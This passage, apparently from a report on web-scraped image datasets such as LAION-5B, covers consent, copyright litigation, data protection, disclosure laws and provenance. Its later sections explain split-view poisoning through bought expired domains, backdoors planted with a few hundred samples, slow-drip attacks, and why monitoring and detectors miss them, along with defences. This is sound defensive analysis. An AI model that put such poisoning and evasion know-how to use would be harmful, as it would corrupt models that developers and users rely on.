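| Who appears in it? | caption | the names of any people, unless the caption happens to give them |
| Did it first appear here? | web address | the date of publication and any earlier address |
| On what terms may others use it? | estimated probability of a watermark | the licence and the owner |
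| Did anyone agree to its use for training? | nothing | any record of a request or an answer |

The web address identifies only the website that hosted the file. Hong and colleagues distinguish four parties: the person the image is about, the copyright owner, the uploader and the operator of the website. For a selfie on a personal blog, one person may be all four. A product photograph usually involves more parties. Suppose the chair's manufacturer hires a photographer and sends the picture to 20 shops, and a blogger copies it from one of them. LAION removed repeated addresses but not repeated pictures, so the index could contain 21 rows for this photograph, none of which leads to the photographer. The shops may have permission to advertise the chair with it but not to let others use it, and the blogger may have no permission at all, but nothing in the rows distinguishes these cases.

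The photograph at the centre of a German lawsuit against LAION has a similar history. According to CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*, the photographer had licensed it to a picture agency, which posted a watermarked copy on its website. A high watermark score suggests that someone claims rights in an image but does not identify them. A team that excludes watermarked images, as Stable Diffusion's developers did for some training stages, would drop the agency's copy but could still keep an unwatermarked copy from the website of one of the agency's customers.

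The Creative Commons licence covers only LAION's index, not the images it links to, so a user who credits LAION as the licence requires still has no permission from the photographers.

### The medical photograph

In September 2022, a Californian artist who goes by the name Lapine searched LAION-5B for her face and found photographs her doctor had taken in 2013. Benj Edwards reported the case for Ars Technica in *Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set* (2022). Lapine had agreed to the use of the photographs only in her medical file. The doctor had since died, and she did not know how they had reached the web.

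According to Hong and colleagues, a member of LAION's team replied that the hosting website was responsible because the curators "are not hosting any of these images". Robert Kneschke, the photographer in the German lawsuit, received a similar answer when he asked LAION to remove his pictures. PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024) reports that LAION told him it kept only a database of links.

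The answer is right about where the file was, and only the website could delete it there. But Lapine would first have to find the website's operator, who may have copied the picture from somebody else, and then repeat the request for every other copy. LAION could have deleted the row that linked to the picture, as it later did when Human Rights Watch supplied links to children's photographs. LAION kept only links, but its programs had downloaded the images to score them.

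A model developer can say that a website published the photograph and a curator listed it, but neither the website nor the curator can delete the developer's local copy. A developer who kept no list of the files it received cannot tell Lapine whether her photographs were among them. This matters because, as Hong and colleagues note, researchers have made Stable Diffusion and Imagen produce almost exact copies of some training images by entering those images' captions. Nobody appears to have shown this for Lapine's photographs.

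### Opt-outs at crawl time and download time

A website operator can list the parts of a site that automated programs should not visit in a file called robots.txt. Common Crawl obeys it, but compliance is voluntary, and Hong and colleagues describe it as not legally enforceable. Many websites began to block AI crawlers only in 2023, too late to keep their pages out of the 2014 to 2022 snapshots that CommonPool comes from.

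Suppose the furniture shop allowed all crawlers in 2021 and banned AI crawlers in 2023. Its chair photograph is still in the index. A team that runs img2dataset in 2026 requests the photograph directly, without reading the shop's current robots.txt, and receives it.

| Signal | Who can set it | Does img2dataset obey it? |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | website operator | no |
| robots tag for an individual image | website operator | yes, by default |
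| Spawning's registry | anyone who finds their image | not by default |

According to Hong and colleagues, a developer of img2dataset gave practical reasons for ignoring robots.txt. LAION-400M has about 413 million images and 5.6 million domains, so reading one robots.txt file per domain would increase the number of requests by only a little more than 1%. Coordination is probably harder, because the links are in random order and many machines may need the rules for the same website.

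The image tags are short instructions, such as "noai", that a web server sends with a picture. The downloader skips pictures that arrive with one, unless the user turns this check off. It never opens the web page that contains the picture, so it would miss an instruction that appears only there. Hong and colleagues point out that an operator who has already banned crawlers from the whole site may see no reason to tag each image as well.

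Neither signal helps a photographer whose work is on someone else's website. Spawning, a company that makes opt-out tools, offered a registry where people could search for their images and ask AI developers not to use them. Hugging Face, which hosts CommonPool's index, connected its dataset pages to Spawning's service. But the photographer still has to find the copies, and a developer has to apply the registry before training. Hong and colleagues doubt that such opt-outs are meaningful consent, because people must first know their image is in the dataset.

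### Kneschke v. LAION

German courts have had to decide whether LAION needed Kneschke's permission to download one of his photographs. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) reproduces the court's press release in English. It reports that in the second half of 2021, LAION took the photograph's address from an existing American dataset, downloaded the preview image from the agency's website and used software to compare the image with its description. The agency's terms prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like".

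According to Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2*, LAION offered at least three defences: the copy was temporary, it was made for text and data mining, and the photographer had implicitly consented. LAION won on the second. German copyright law has two exceptions for text and data mining, which is the automated analysis of works to obtain information. Section 44b is open to anyone, but copyright owners can opt out. Section 60d is open only to research organisations that meet certain conditions, such as having non-commercial purposes, and owners cannot opt out.

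The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024 under the research exception. According to Pesch's translation in *The case of LAION* (2025), the court treated creating a free public dataset as non-commercial even if companies later use it.

The Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025 and held that both exceptions applied. LAION had copied the photograph, so it needed permission or an exception. The copy fell under Section 44b because checking whether a picture matches its caption was itself an analysis to obtain information. The court therefore did not need to decide whether training a model also counts as mining, though Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* reports that the court saw no reason to exclude training.

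The agency's ban did not count as an opt-out, because the law requires opt-outs to be machine-readable. It was an ordinary English-style prohibition on bots, scraping and similar activities, and it did not mention text and data mining. Software would have had to interpret the wording, which the court found no program could do in 2021. Language models can now interpret such wording, so the same ban might be valid against a download made today. The court expressly left open what a valid opt-out now requires, according to photoscala's *OLG-Urteil im Fall LAION* (2026).

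AG Bildkunst, a German group that represents image creators, regards the ruling as a guide to getting around copyright, because a non-profit can collect pictures under the research exception, without paying or respecting opt-outs, and companies can then use the result. The objection has merit, since the index saves a company most of the work of finding and filtering images. But the company still has to download the pictures, which creates new copies. If its purposes are commercial, it does not meet the conditions of Section 60d and would have to rely on Section 44b, under which a valid opt-out would stop it.

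The accounts differ on how far the appeal court went. photoscala and Hogan Lovells write that it classed later uses of the dataset as applied research too. According to the narrower summary that CEPIC reproduces, possible commercial use does not prevent the creation of the dataset from being research.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. Six days later, Preiss (2026) reported in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* that the judges were poised to send questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date for their decision. That decision could be the referral, which would postpone a final ruling.

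Another AI copyright case before the EU court, about a Hungarian publisher's articles and Google's Gemini chatbot, may not settle the matter. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) called the questions about training hypothetical and inadmissible because nothing indicated that Google had trained on the articles. Szpunar discussed them anyway and saw no unreasonable prejudice to copyright owners. His opinion does not bind the court, which could decline to answer those questions. A referral from the LAION case would at least concern a copy that the curator undoubtedly made.

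Courts have also judged developers separately from curators. In a case about song lyrics in ChatGPT, a Munich court held in November 2025 that Section 44b covers copies made while assembling training data but not those made during training. According to the judgment's headnotes in Gesetze Bayern (2025), a Bavarian legal database, lyrics memorised by a model also count as copies. The same month, the High Court in London found that Stable Diffusion did not contain infringing copies of Getty Images' photographs. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself during the trial, so the court ruled on the finished model. The summary of this result in Mondaq's *AI And Copyright*, "Training is not copying", is therefore too broad.

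### Data protection

Data protection law protects the person in a picture, separately from the copyright that protects the photographer. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, and Hong and colleagues stress that it has no general exemption for material already on the public web. LAION is based in Germany, so the regulation applies to its work wherever the person in the picture lives.

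Health data such as Lapine's photographs receive extra protection. An organisation may process them only under specific conditions, one of which is that the person has manifestly made the data public. Lapine had not, but a curator could not know this from the row, because the same photograph, caption and type of address could have come from a patient who published her own pictures to inform others.

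Hong and colleagues see a wider conflict with two GDPR principles: organisations should collect personal data for a specified purpose, and they should collect no more than that purpose requires. The makers of CommonPool gathered 12.8 billion image-text pairs because some might improve a model. The GDPR relaxes certain duties for scientific research, with safeguards, so the conflict does not by itself prove that every such dataset is unlawful. Whether a dataset is lawful depends on the legal basis, the safeguards and who uses the data.

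American state laws leave larger gaps. California's privacy law applies to companies above certain size thresholds, so it might cover a technology firm that downloads CommonPool but not the academics who compiled it. It also excludes information that a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made public. Oregon's law can apply to non-profits but has a similar exclusion. The protection either law gives someone in a web-scraped dataset therefore depends on how their picture became public, and the index does not record that.

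### Disclosure laws

Two newer laws require developers to describe their training data. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, using the European Commission's template. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who don't comply up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a high-level summary of their datasets.

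| Information | EU summary | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets such as LAION-5B | name and link if the dataset exceeds 3% of the public data used for that type of content | sources or owners of the datasets |
| The developer's own web crawl | top 10% of domains by amount of content; fewer for small companies | general description, with no list of domains |
| Amount of data | broad ranges | number of data points, which may be a range |
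| Rights and personal data | measures to respect copyright opt-outs | whether the datasets include copyrighted material or personal information |
| Individual images | not required | not required |

If a summary lists LAION-5B, Lapine can search the index for her photograph. A match would show that the developer could have downloaded the photograph, but not that the link worked or that the photograph passed the developer's filters. If the developer crawled the web itself, a clinic's small website would probably fall outside the top 10% of domains, and Lapine would have no public index to search.

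These duties at least force developers to describe data that many have said nothing about. A large picture agency could learn from a list of domains that a developer had crawled its website, but an individual photographer whose work is scattered across other people's websites would learn much less.

### Datasheets and audits of licences

In a datasheet, curators answer standard questions about a dataset, such as why they made it, how they collected it and what it should not be used for. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). Hong and colleagues report that CommonPool's datasheet acknowledges that the dataset very probably contains sensitive data. This warns users about the dataset as a whole but doesn't identify which images are sensitive.

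The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where training data comes from, checks such records against their sources. In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Longpre and colleagues examined more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% and listed the wrong one for more than half of the rest. An audit of this kind can correct a dataset's listed licence. LAION-5B's own licence is already clear, but the terms for each of its 5.85 billion images are unknown.

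### What a signed image can prove

Content Credentials record an image's history in the file itself. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the technical standard. When the photographer saves the picture of the chair, a camera or editing program can do the following:

1. It computes a cryptographic hash of the image.
2. It combines the hash with statements about the image, such as who made it, when, and with what edits. The result is called a manifest.
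3. It signs the manifest with a secret key. A certificate links the key to a company, person or device.

Anyone can then check the signature and recompute the hash. If the signature is valid and the hash matches, the key holder signed the manifest, and nobody has changed it or the image since.

Signed statements can still be false. Someone could photograph another person's print and sign the result as their own work. A doctor's camera could also produce a valid signature on a picture that the patient never agreed to publish. A signature doesn't rule out an earlier version of the image either. A missing signature means even less, because most pictures have never had one. C2PA released the first version of its standard in January 2022, as LAION was finishing its collection, so hardly any images in LAION-5B can have had these credentials when LAION first downloaded them.

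Nobody appears to have measured how often Content Credentials survive scraping at the scale of these datasets. Carlini and colleagues found that 62% of the CC3M images still online after five years had changed, which gives a rough idea of the losses on websites. Any signatures on the changed files would have failed the check, even if a website had only resized the image. Many websites also remove metadata from uploaded images, so some signatures would have disappeared before a curator saw them.

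The downloader, img2dataset, also drops the original manifest when it shrinks an image and writes a new file, so a team would have to check the signature and store the manifest before this step. Newer versions of Content Credentials can add an invisible watermark that helps software find a lost manifest in an online database. Recovery depends on the watermark surviving changes to the image and on someone maintaining the database.

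A manifest can also include a machine-readable statement that the owner does not allow AI training. Unlike robots.txt, this statement can stay with the photograph when another website copies it. It would help a photographer in Kneschke's position only if the agency and later websites preserved it and the downloader read it before shrinking the picture.

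## Why ordinary security monitoring misses dataset contents

Organisations that train image models usually have tools that look for malicious software, altered files and unusual network traffic. These tools show whether a computer system is working as its owners intended. A downloader that stores a politician's face with the caption "Green Apple Chair" is working as intended, because it requested an address from the index and saved the valid image that came back.

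### What the usual tools check

| Tool | What it checks | A problem it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Malware scanner | whether a file contains harmful code | a model file that runs an attacker's program when someone opens it |
| File-integrity monitoring | whether stored files have changed | an intruder replacing images in the local copy |
| Encrypted connection | whether data really came from the named domain | someone on the network swapping an image on its way |
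| Software bill of materials | which components a product includes, in which versions | a product that still includes a withdrawn component |
| Vulnerability database | which software versions have known flaws | an outdated program for opening images |
| Network monitoring | which computers communicate, and how much | a training server sending files to an unknown address |

A poisoned picture is a valid image with no harmful code, so a malware scanner has nothing to find. A photograph with a small checkerboard patch opens normally in any viewer and does nothing to the computer. The harm comes from what a model learns from it. A scanned passport or an illegal photograph contains no harmful code either.

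*ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit MITRE still updates, has separate entries for harmful code and harmful data. The entry "Embed Malware" covers model files in formats such as pickle, which can run commands when a program loads them. A scanner can search for those commands. The entry "Training Data Poisoning" covers altered samples and labels. According to the entry, their effect on a model may last after the poisoned data is gone, when there may be no bad file left to scan.

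File-integrity monitoring compares each file with a hash recorded earlier, usually when the file arrived. If someone bought a furniture shop's domain and replaced a photo of a chair with a politician's portrait before the download, the recorded hash is the portrait's. The monitoring tool would not flag the portrait, but it would flag a later change back to the original photo.

An encrypted connection proves only that the image came from the domain in the address. Anyone who buys an expired domain can get a valid certificate for it. Carlini and colleagues did this for the domains they bought, using the free service Let's Encrypt.

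A software bill of materials might list "LAION-2B-en, 2022 release" both for a team that downloaded the images in 2022 and for one that downloaded them in 2023, even if several domains had changed owners in between.

Vulnerability databases such as CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) give each published software flaw a number and list the affected versions, so a company can search its systems for them. They don't usually cover individual dataset rows, which fit this scheme poorly. The link in a row can return a harmless image in January, a poisoned one in March and nothing in June, so an entry would need dates as well as a version. For an illegal image, a public entry would also reveal where to find it.

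Network monitoring works best when a computer normally contacts few other computers, so that a new contact stands out. A team that downloads LAION-400M contacts 5.6 million domains, most of them probably for the first time. Changed content doesn't stand out either, since about three quarters of those domains hosted at least one modified image within a year of the release. The traffic may not look like a bulk download in the logs, because the download tool img2dataset identified itself as a 2020 version of Firefox.

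Some security services warn about recently registered domains, which could expose one that an attacker has just bought. The attacker can avoid this by waiting a few months after registering the domain before replacing any images.

### Why a good detector still gives mostly false alarms

Suppose a company adds a detector that examines the images themselves, and an attacker has poisoned 1,000 of the 408 million image-text pairs that Carlini and colleagues counted in LAION-400M. Poisoning that many worked in their experiment. Suppose also that the detector catches 99% of poisoned images and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones.

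Let *N* be the number of images, *K* the number of poisoned ones, *t* the share of poisoned images that the detector catches, and *f* the share of clean images it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{tK}{tK+f(N-K)}=\frac{0.99\times 1{,}000}{0.99\times 1{,}000+0.001\times 407{,}999{,}000}=\frac{990}{408{,}989}\approx 0.24\%$$

The detector gives 990 true alarms and about 408,000 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 400 is correct. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need about 28 40-hour weeks to check them all, and might still not recognise a poisoned picture.

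The number of alarms wouldn't reveal the attack either. A clean dataset would produce about 408,000 alarms and the poisoned one about 409,000. Nobody would know the false-alarm rate precisely enough to notice a difference of 0.25%.

For half of the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean image in 412,000. If a second test with the same error rates were applied to the flagged images, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would leave 980 poisoned images and 408 clean ones, so 71% of the remaining flags would be right. In practice, an unusual but harmless picture that triggers one test is more likely than others to trigger the next, so the real percentage would be lower.

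An alarm for every changed image would produce far too many false alarms. Carlini and colleagues counted 183 million modified images by August 2022, so if 1,000 of those had been poisoned, only one alarm in 183,000 would have flagged a poisoned image.

The same detector could still be useful as a filter. If the company deleted every flagged image without reviewing it, it would lose only 0.1% of the dataset, and only ten of the poisoned images would remain. A false alarm matters far less when it removes one picture out of hundreds of millions than when a person has to investigate it.

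With automatic deletion, however, the company wouldn't learn that somebody had attacked it, which domains were involved, or whether earlier models had trained on the same pictures. The false alarms might also mostly be images of rare subjects, which would then disappear from the data. And a detector's 99% rate applies only to the kinds of attack its developers tested, so the rate may be much lower for new kinds.

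### What official guidance recommends

The most detailed government advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the advice.

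Much of the guidance is general security advice, such as encrypting data, restricting access and erasing old drives properly. These measures protect a local copy once a team has it. But the guidance also names LAION-2B and COYO-700M as vulnerable to split-view poisoning, and recommends five measures against it:

1. The curator attaches a cryptographic hash to every item in the dataset.
2. The downloader checks the hashes and discards anything that doesn't match.
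3. The curator downloads the data again from time to time to look for changes.
4. If an item's content has changed in any way, the curator removes it from the list or flags it for review.
5. The curator certifies, as far as possible, that the dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when it was published.

The first two make up the defence that Carlini and colleagues proposed, and they would lose harmlessly resized pictures in the same way. The third is feasible, since ten computers can download all of LAION-5B in about a week. The fourth is much harder at this scale. The curators of CC3M, one of the smallest of these datasets, would have had 1.8 million changed images to review after five years. They would probably have to remove most of them without looking at them, and the removals would protect only people who used the updated index.

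The agencies also want suppliers of datasets and models to certify that their systems are free from *known* compromised data. A supplier can honestly certify a dataset that nobody has examined closely, so until an audit has found something, the certificate is little evidence of what LAION-5B's 5.85 billion links return.

The NSA guidance treats LAION's datasets as "curated" and separates them from "web-crawled" datasets, which have no trusted curator. It advises organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data not to use it until some kind of trust infrastructure exists. Programs selected nearly everything in LAION-5B too, which weakens the distinction. A published index adds a fixed list to which a curator can attach hashes. An organisation that used LAION-5B without hashes would have little more protection than one that crawled the web itself.

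The agencies also recommend adding more clean training data, so that it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. They limit this advice to cases with few poisoned examples. But in the tests on CC3M and on language models, a few hundred poisoned examples were enough to create a backdoor, even as the amount of clean data grew many times over. Extra clean data probably helps more against an attack on an ordinary concept, such as dogs.

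The other recommendation is to watch how a model's performance changes. The NSA guidance suggests that gradual changes are more likely to come from data drift, a natural shift in the inputs a model receives, while abrupt ones point to an attack. A backdoor may cause neither, because it is in the model from the first day and may not affect accuracy on ordinary images. Measured performance would change only when somebody used the trigger, and a few misclassified images a day would hardly move an average. *Data poisoning*, an overview by the security company Vectra AI, also describes "slow-drip" attacks, which spread small corruptions over time so that no single change prompts a review, and these would look like drift under the NSA guidance.

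Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) are more cautious about detection in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They recommend the same hash checks to detect replaced images, but warn that finding poisoned data in a large training corpus "may be very difficult". They say that scanning model files for vulnerabilities handles some supply-chain risks, but that finding a backdoor requires new methods, such as studying a model's internal workings or looking for triggers in its inputs.

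Vassilev and colleagues also advise developers to treat a model as an untrusted component and design the rest of the system to limit the damage from a wrong output. For example, an online shop that uses a CLIP-based filter to block indecent pictures could let sellers ask a person to review a blocked picture. The attack on Stable Diffusion's safety filter would then delay a competitor's listing instead of removing it. This advice is useful because developers can follow it without first finding the poisoned images.

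NIST published its voluntary document in March 2025 and a corrected version that April. The 2026.07 release of MITRE's catalogue includes a "Training Data Poisoning" entry, revised on 31 July 2026 and rated "Realized", MITRE's label for techniques that attackers have used in practice. That rating covers every kind of training data and doesn't mean that anyone has attacked LAION-5B. PromptRiskDB's *Web-Scale Data Poisoning* reproduces the ATLAS case study of the split-view attack and classes the attack as an exercise.

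The clearest evidence that anyone follows this advice is that six datasets added image hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted their curators, which happened before the NSA guidance came out. Some later datasets have hashes and others don't. A direct warning may have more effect than published advice, but these are too few cases to establish a pattern. The NSA guidance gives no figures on how many curators publish hashes or how many teams check them.

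### Bills of materials for datasets

An AI bill of materials extends the software bill of materials to the models and datasets behind a product. PromptRiskDB's copy of an ATLAS entry lists it as a measure against poisoning, along with keeping a detailed history of each dataset and verifying published data before use.

Two widely used formats for software bills of materials, SPDX and CycloneDX, can also describe datasets. SPDX 3.0, published in 2024, has fields for a dataset's size, intended use, known biases and method of collection. It also has a category for datasets that, like LAION-5B, users must reassemble with a scraping script. But this category shows only that a team downloaded the images afresh, and doesn't identify the images it received.

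An entry for a local copy would need to identify the download as well as the dataset. The following fields would cover most of the differences between copies:

| Field | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Hash of the index | whether two teams used the same list of links |
| First and last day of the download | whether it overlapped with the known takeover of a domain |
| Version and settings of the downloader | whether it blurred faces or checked hashes |
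| Images requested and received | how much of the dataset is missing |
| One hash covering every file | whether two teams have exactly the same images |
| Later deletions | whether the team removed images that turned out to be illegal |

A team can compute a single hash from its list of file hashes, in the same way as the final hash in a public log. This single hash would nearly always differ between teams. To find out which images differ, they would have to compare their full lists, which take up to 187 gigabytes for LAION-5B. The bill of materials could include the single hash and say where the team keeps the full list.

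Datasets built from other datasets are harder to record. An entry for MONET would have to name LAION-2B-en, COYO-700M and its other sources, each with its own download, and the three generators that produced some of its images. It should also name the models that filtered the data, such as the Aesthetics Predictor. A list of sources could easily omit this model because it contributes no images, but it influences which ones a generator learns from.

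Even a complete bill of materials doesn't show whether the images are safe. If every team received the same poisoned image, their entries would still match.

### Recording each download

Today's tools could do more if teams kept better records and monitored their data sources. The simplest addition is a download log that records, for each row, the time, the final URL after any redirects, and a hash of the file before it is shrunk. At about 100 bytes a row, the log for LAION-5B would take up 585 gigabytes, a small fraction of the space the images need.

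Suppose a researcher reports in 2026 that somebody controlled a furniture shop's domain from March to June 2023. A team that logged the source and time of each download can find every file it received from that domain in those months. Without that log, the team knows only that the domain is in the dataset's index, and can't tell whether it downloaded the shop's picture of a chair or the picture of a politician that replaced it.

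The team couldn't detect an attack from the log alone. Unless the curator has published a hash of the original, the team has nothing to compare the file with on the day it arrives. The log also wouldn't help the team detect an image that somebody poisoned before the curator collected it.

The NSA guidance goes further and recommends a signed, append-only database, in which a team can add entries but not change them. A resized or cropped image would go in as a new entry. The team would check the database's certificate before each training run and stop if the check failed. This would catch someone inside the company who altered images after the download. But a strictly append-only database would also prevent the team from deleting an illegal image. The agencies accept that a team may need to delete older material that is no longer relevant. For illegal images, a team could delete the file and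 keep only its hash and a note of the deletion.

### Watching who owns the domains

Checking domain ownership targets the split-view attack more directly than checking images. Before downloading, a team could look up when each domain's current registration began and skip the domain if that was after the curator collected the data. If the furniture shop's domain was in the index by January 2022 but its current registration dates from 2023, the domain probably lapsed and someone registered it again.

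At 500 domain-name lookups a second, the limit Carlini and colleagues set for themselves, checking the 5.6 million domains in LAION-400M would take about three hours. These lookups show only whether a name exists. Collecting registration dates would take much longer because they come from separate records, and the services that provide them often limit requests.

Such a check would probably give far fewer false alarms than a search for changed pictures. Carlini and colleagues combined the two signs in their search of CC3M and had only three domains left to investigate, which is a manageable number for a person, unlike 1.8 million changed pictures.

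Like that search, the check would miss hacked websites and owners who replaced their own pictures. It could also miss a domain that the first owner sold before it expired, since the original registration date may stay the same. The search in CC3M left out domains with ten images or fewer, which a careful attacker might prefer, but including them would lengthen the list of suspects.

A domain can also change owners during a download that takes weeks, so a team would have to check the dates again at the end, at least for the domains that supplied the most images.

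### Tracing an image to the models trained on it

Lineage is the record that connects an image to everything made from it. Because one index supplies many users, and each may supply many others, Hong and colleagues argue that correcting a problem in the dataset may work better than correcting each model.

If the chair photograph turns out to be poisoned after models have been trained, a developer should be able to find the local copies of the dataset that include it, the training stages that used those copies and the models built on those stages. For Stable Diffusion v1-4, that could mean checking four training stages. A list of the data used in the final stage would miss a picture used only in the first.

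Lineage records would help a developer avoid the mistake of cleaning a dataset while still distributing a model trained on the old version. They wouldn't detect the bad image or remove what a model had learned from it. The NSA guidance tells organisations to track training data through successive models and to be cautious about any model whose supplier gives no assurances. But when developers keep their training data secret, organisations can't trace a model's lineage past its supplier.

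### Receiving notices of removed images

A team that finished its download in 2022 had no automatic way to learn that Thiel's audit had found illegal images a year later. A curator could send every registered user a removal notice listing the rows to delete. The user's program would delete the files, record the deletion, and use the lineage records to find the affected models. Without such notices, users with old copies of LAION-5B must compare their whole index with a new release.

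For CSAM, a plain list of deleted rows would be dangerous for the same reason that LAION couldn't simply delete the illegal rows from its index. Hashing the addresses wouldn't solve this, because anyone with the old index could hash every address in it and look for matches. A curator could hide the illegal rows among harmless ones in each notice, as LAION did in its new release. But the curator would probably have to collect many reports first, which would leave illegal images in use for longer.

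Notices would cover only images that someone had already reported. They wouldn't reach people who got their copy of the dataset from a colleague or an unofficial website, and recipients could ignore them. Notices would also need to be signed, because an attacker could otherwise send a false one and trick users into deleting legitimate images, such as most of the clean images of a subject the attacker wanted to corrupt.
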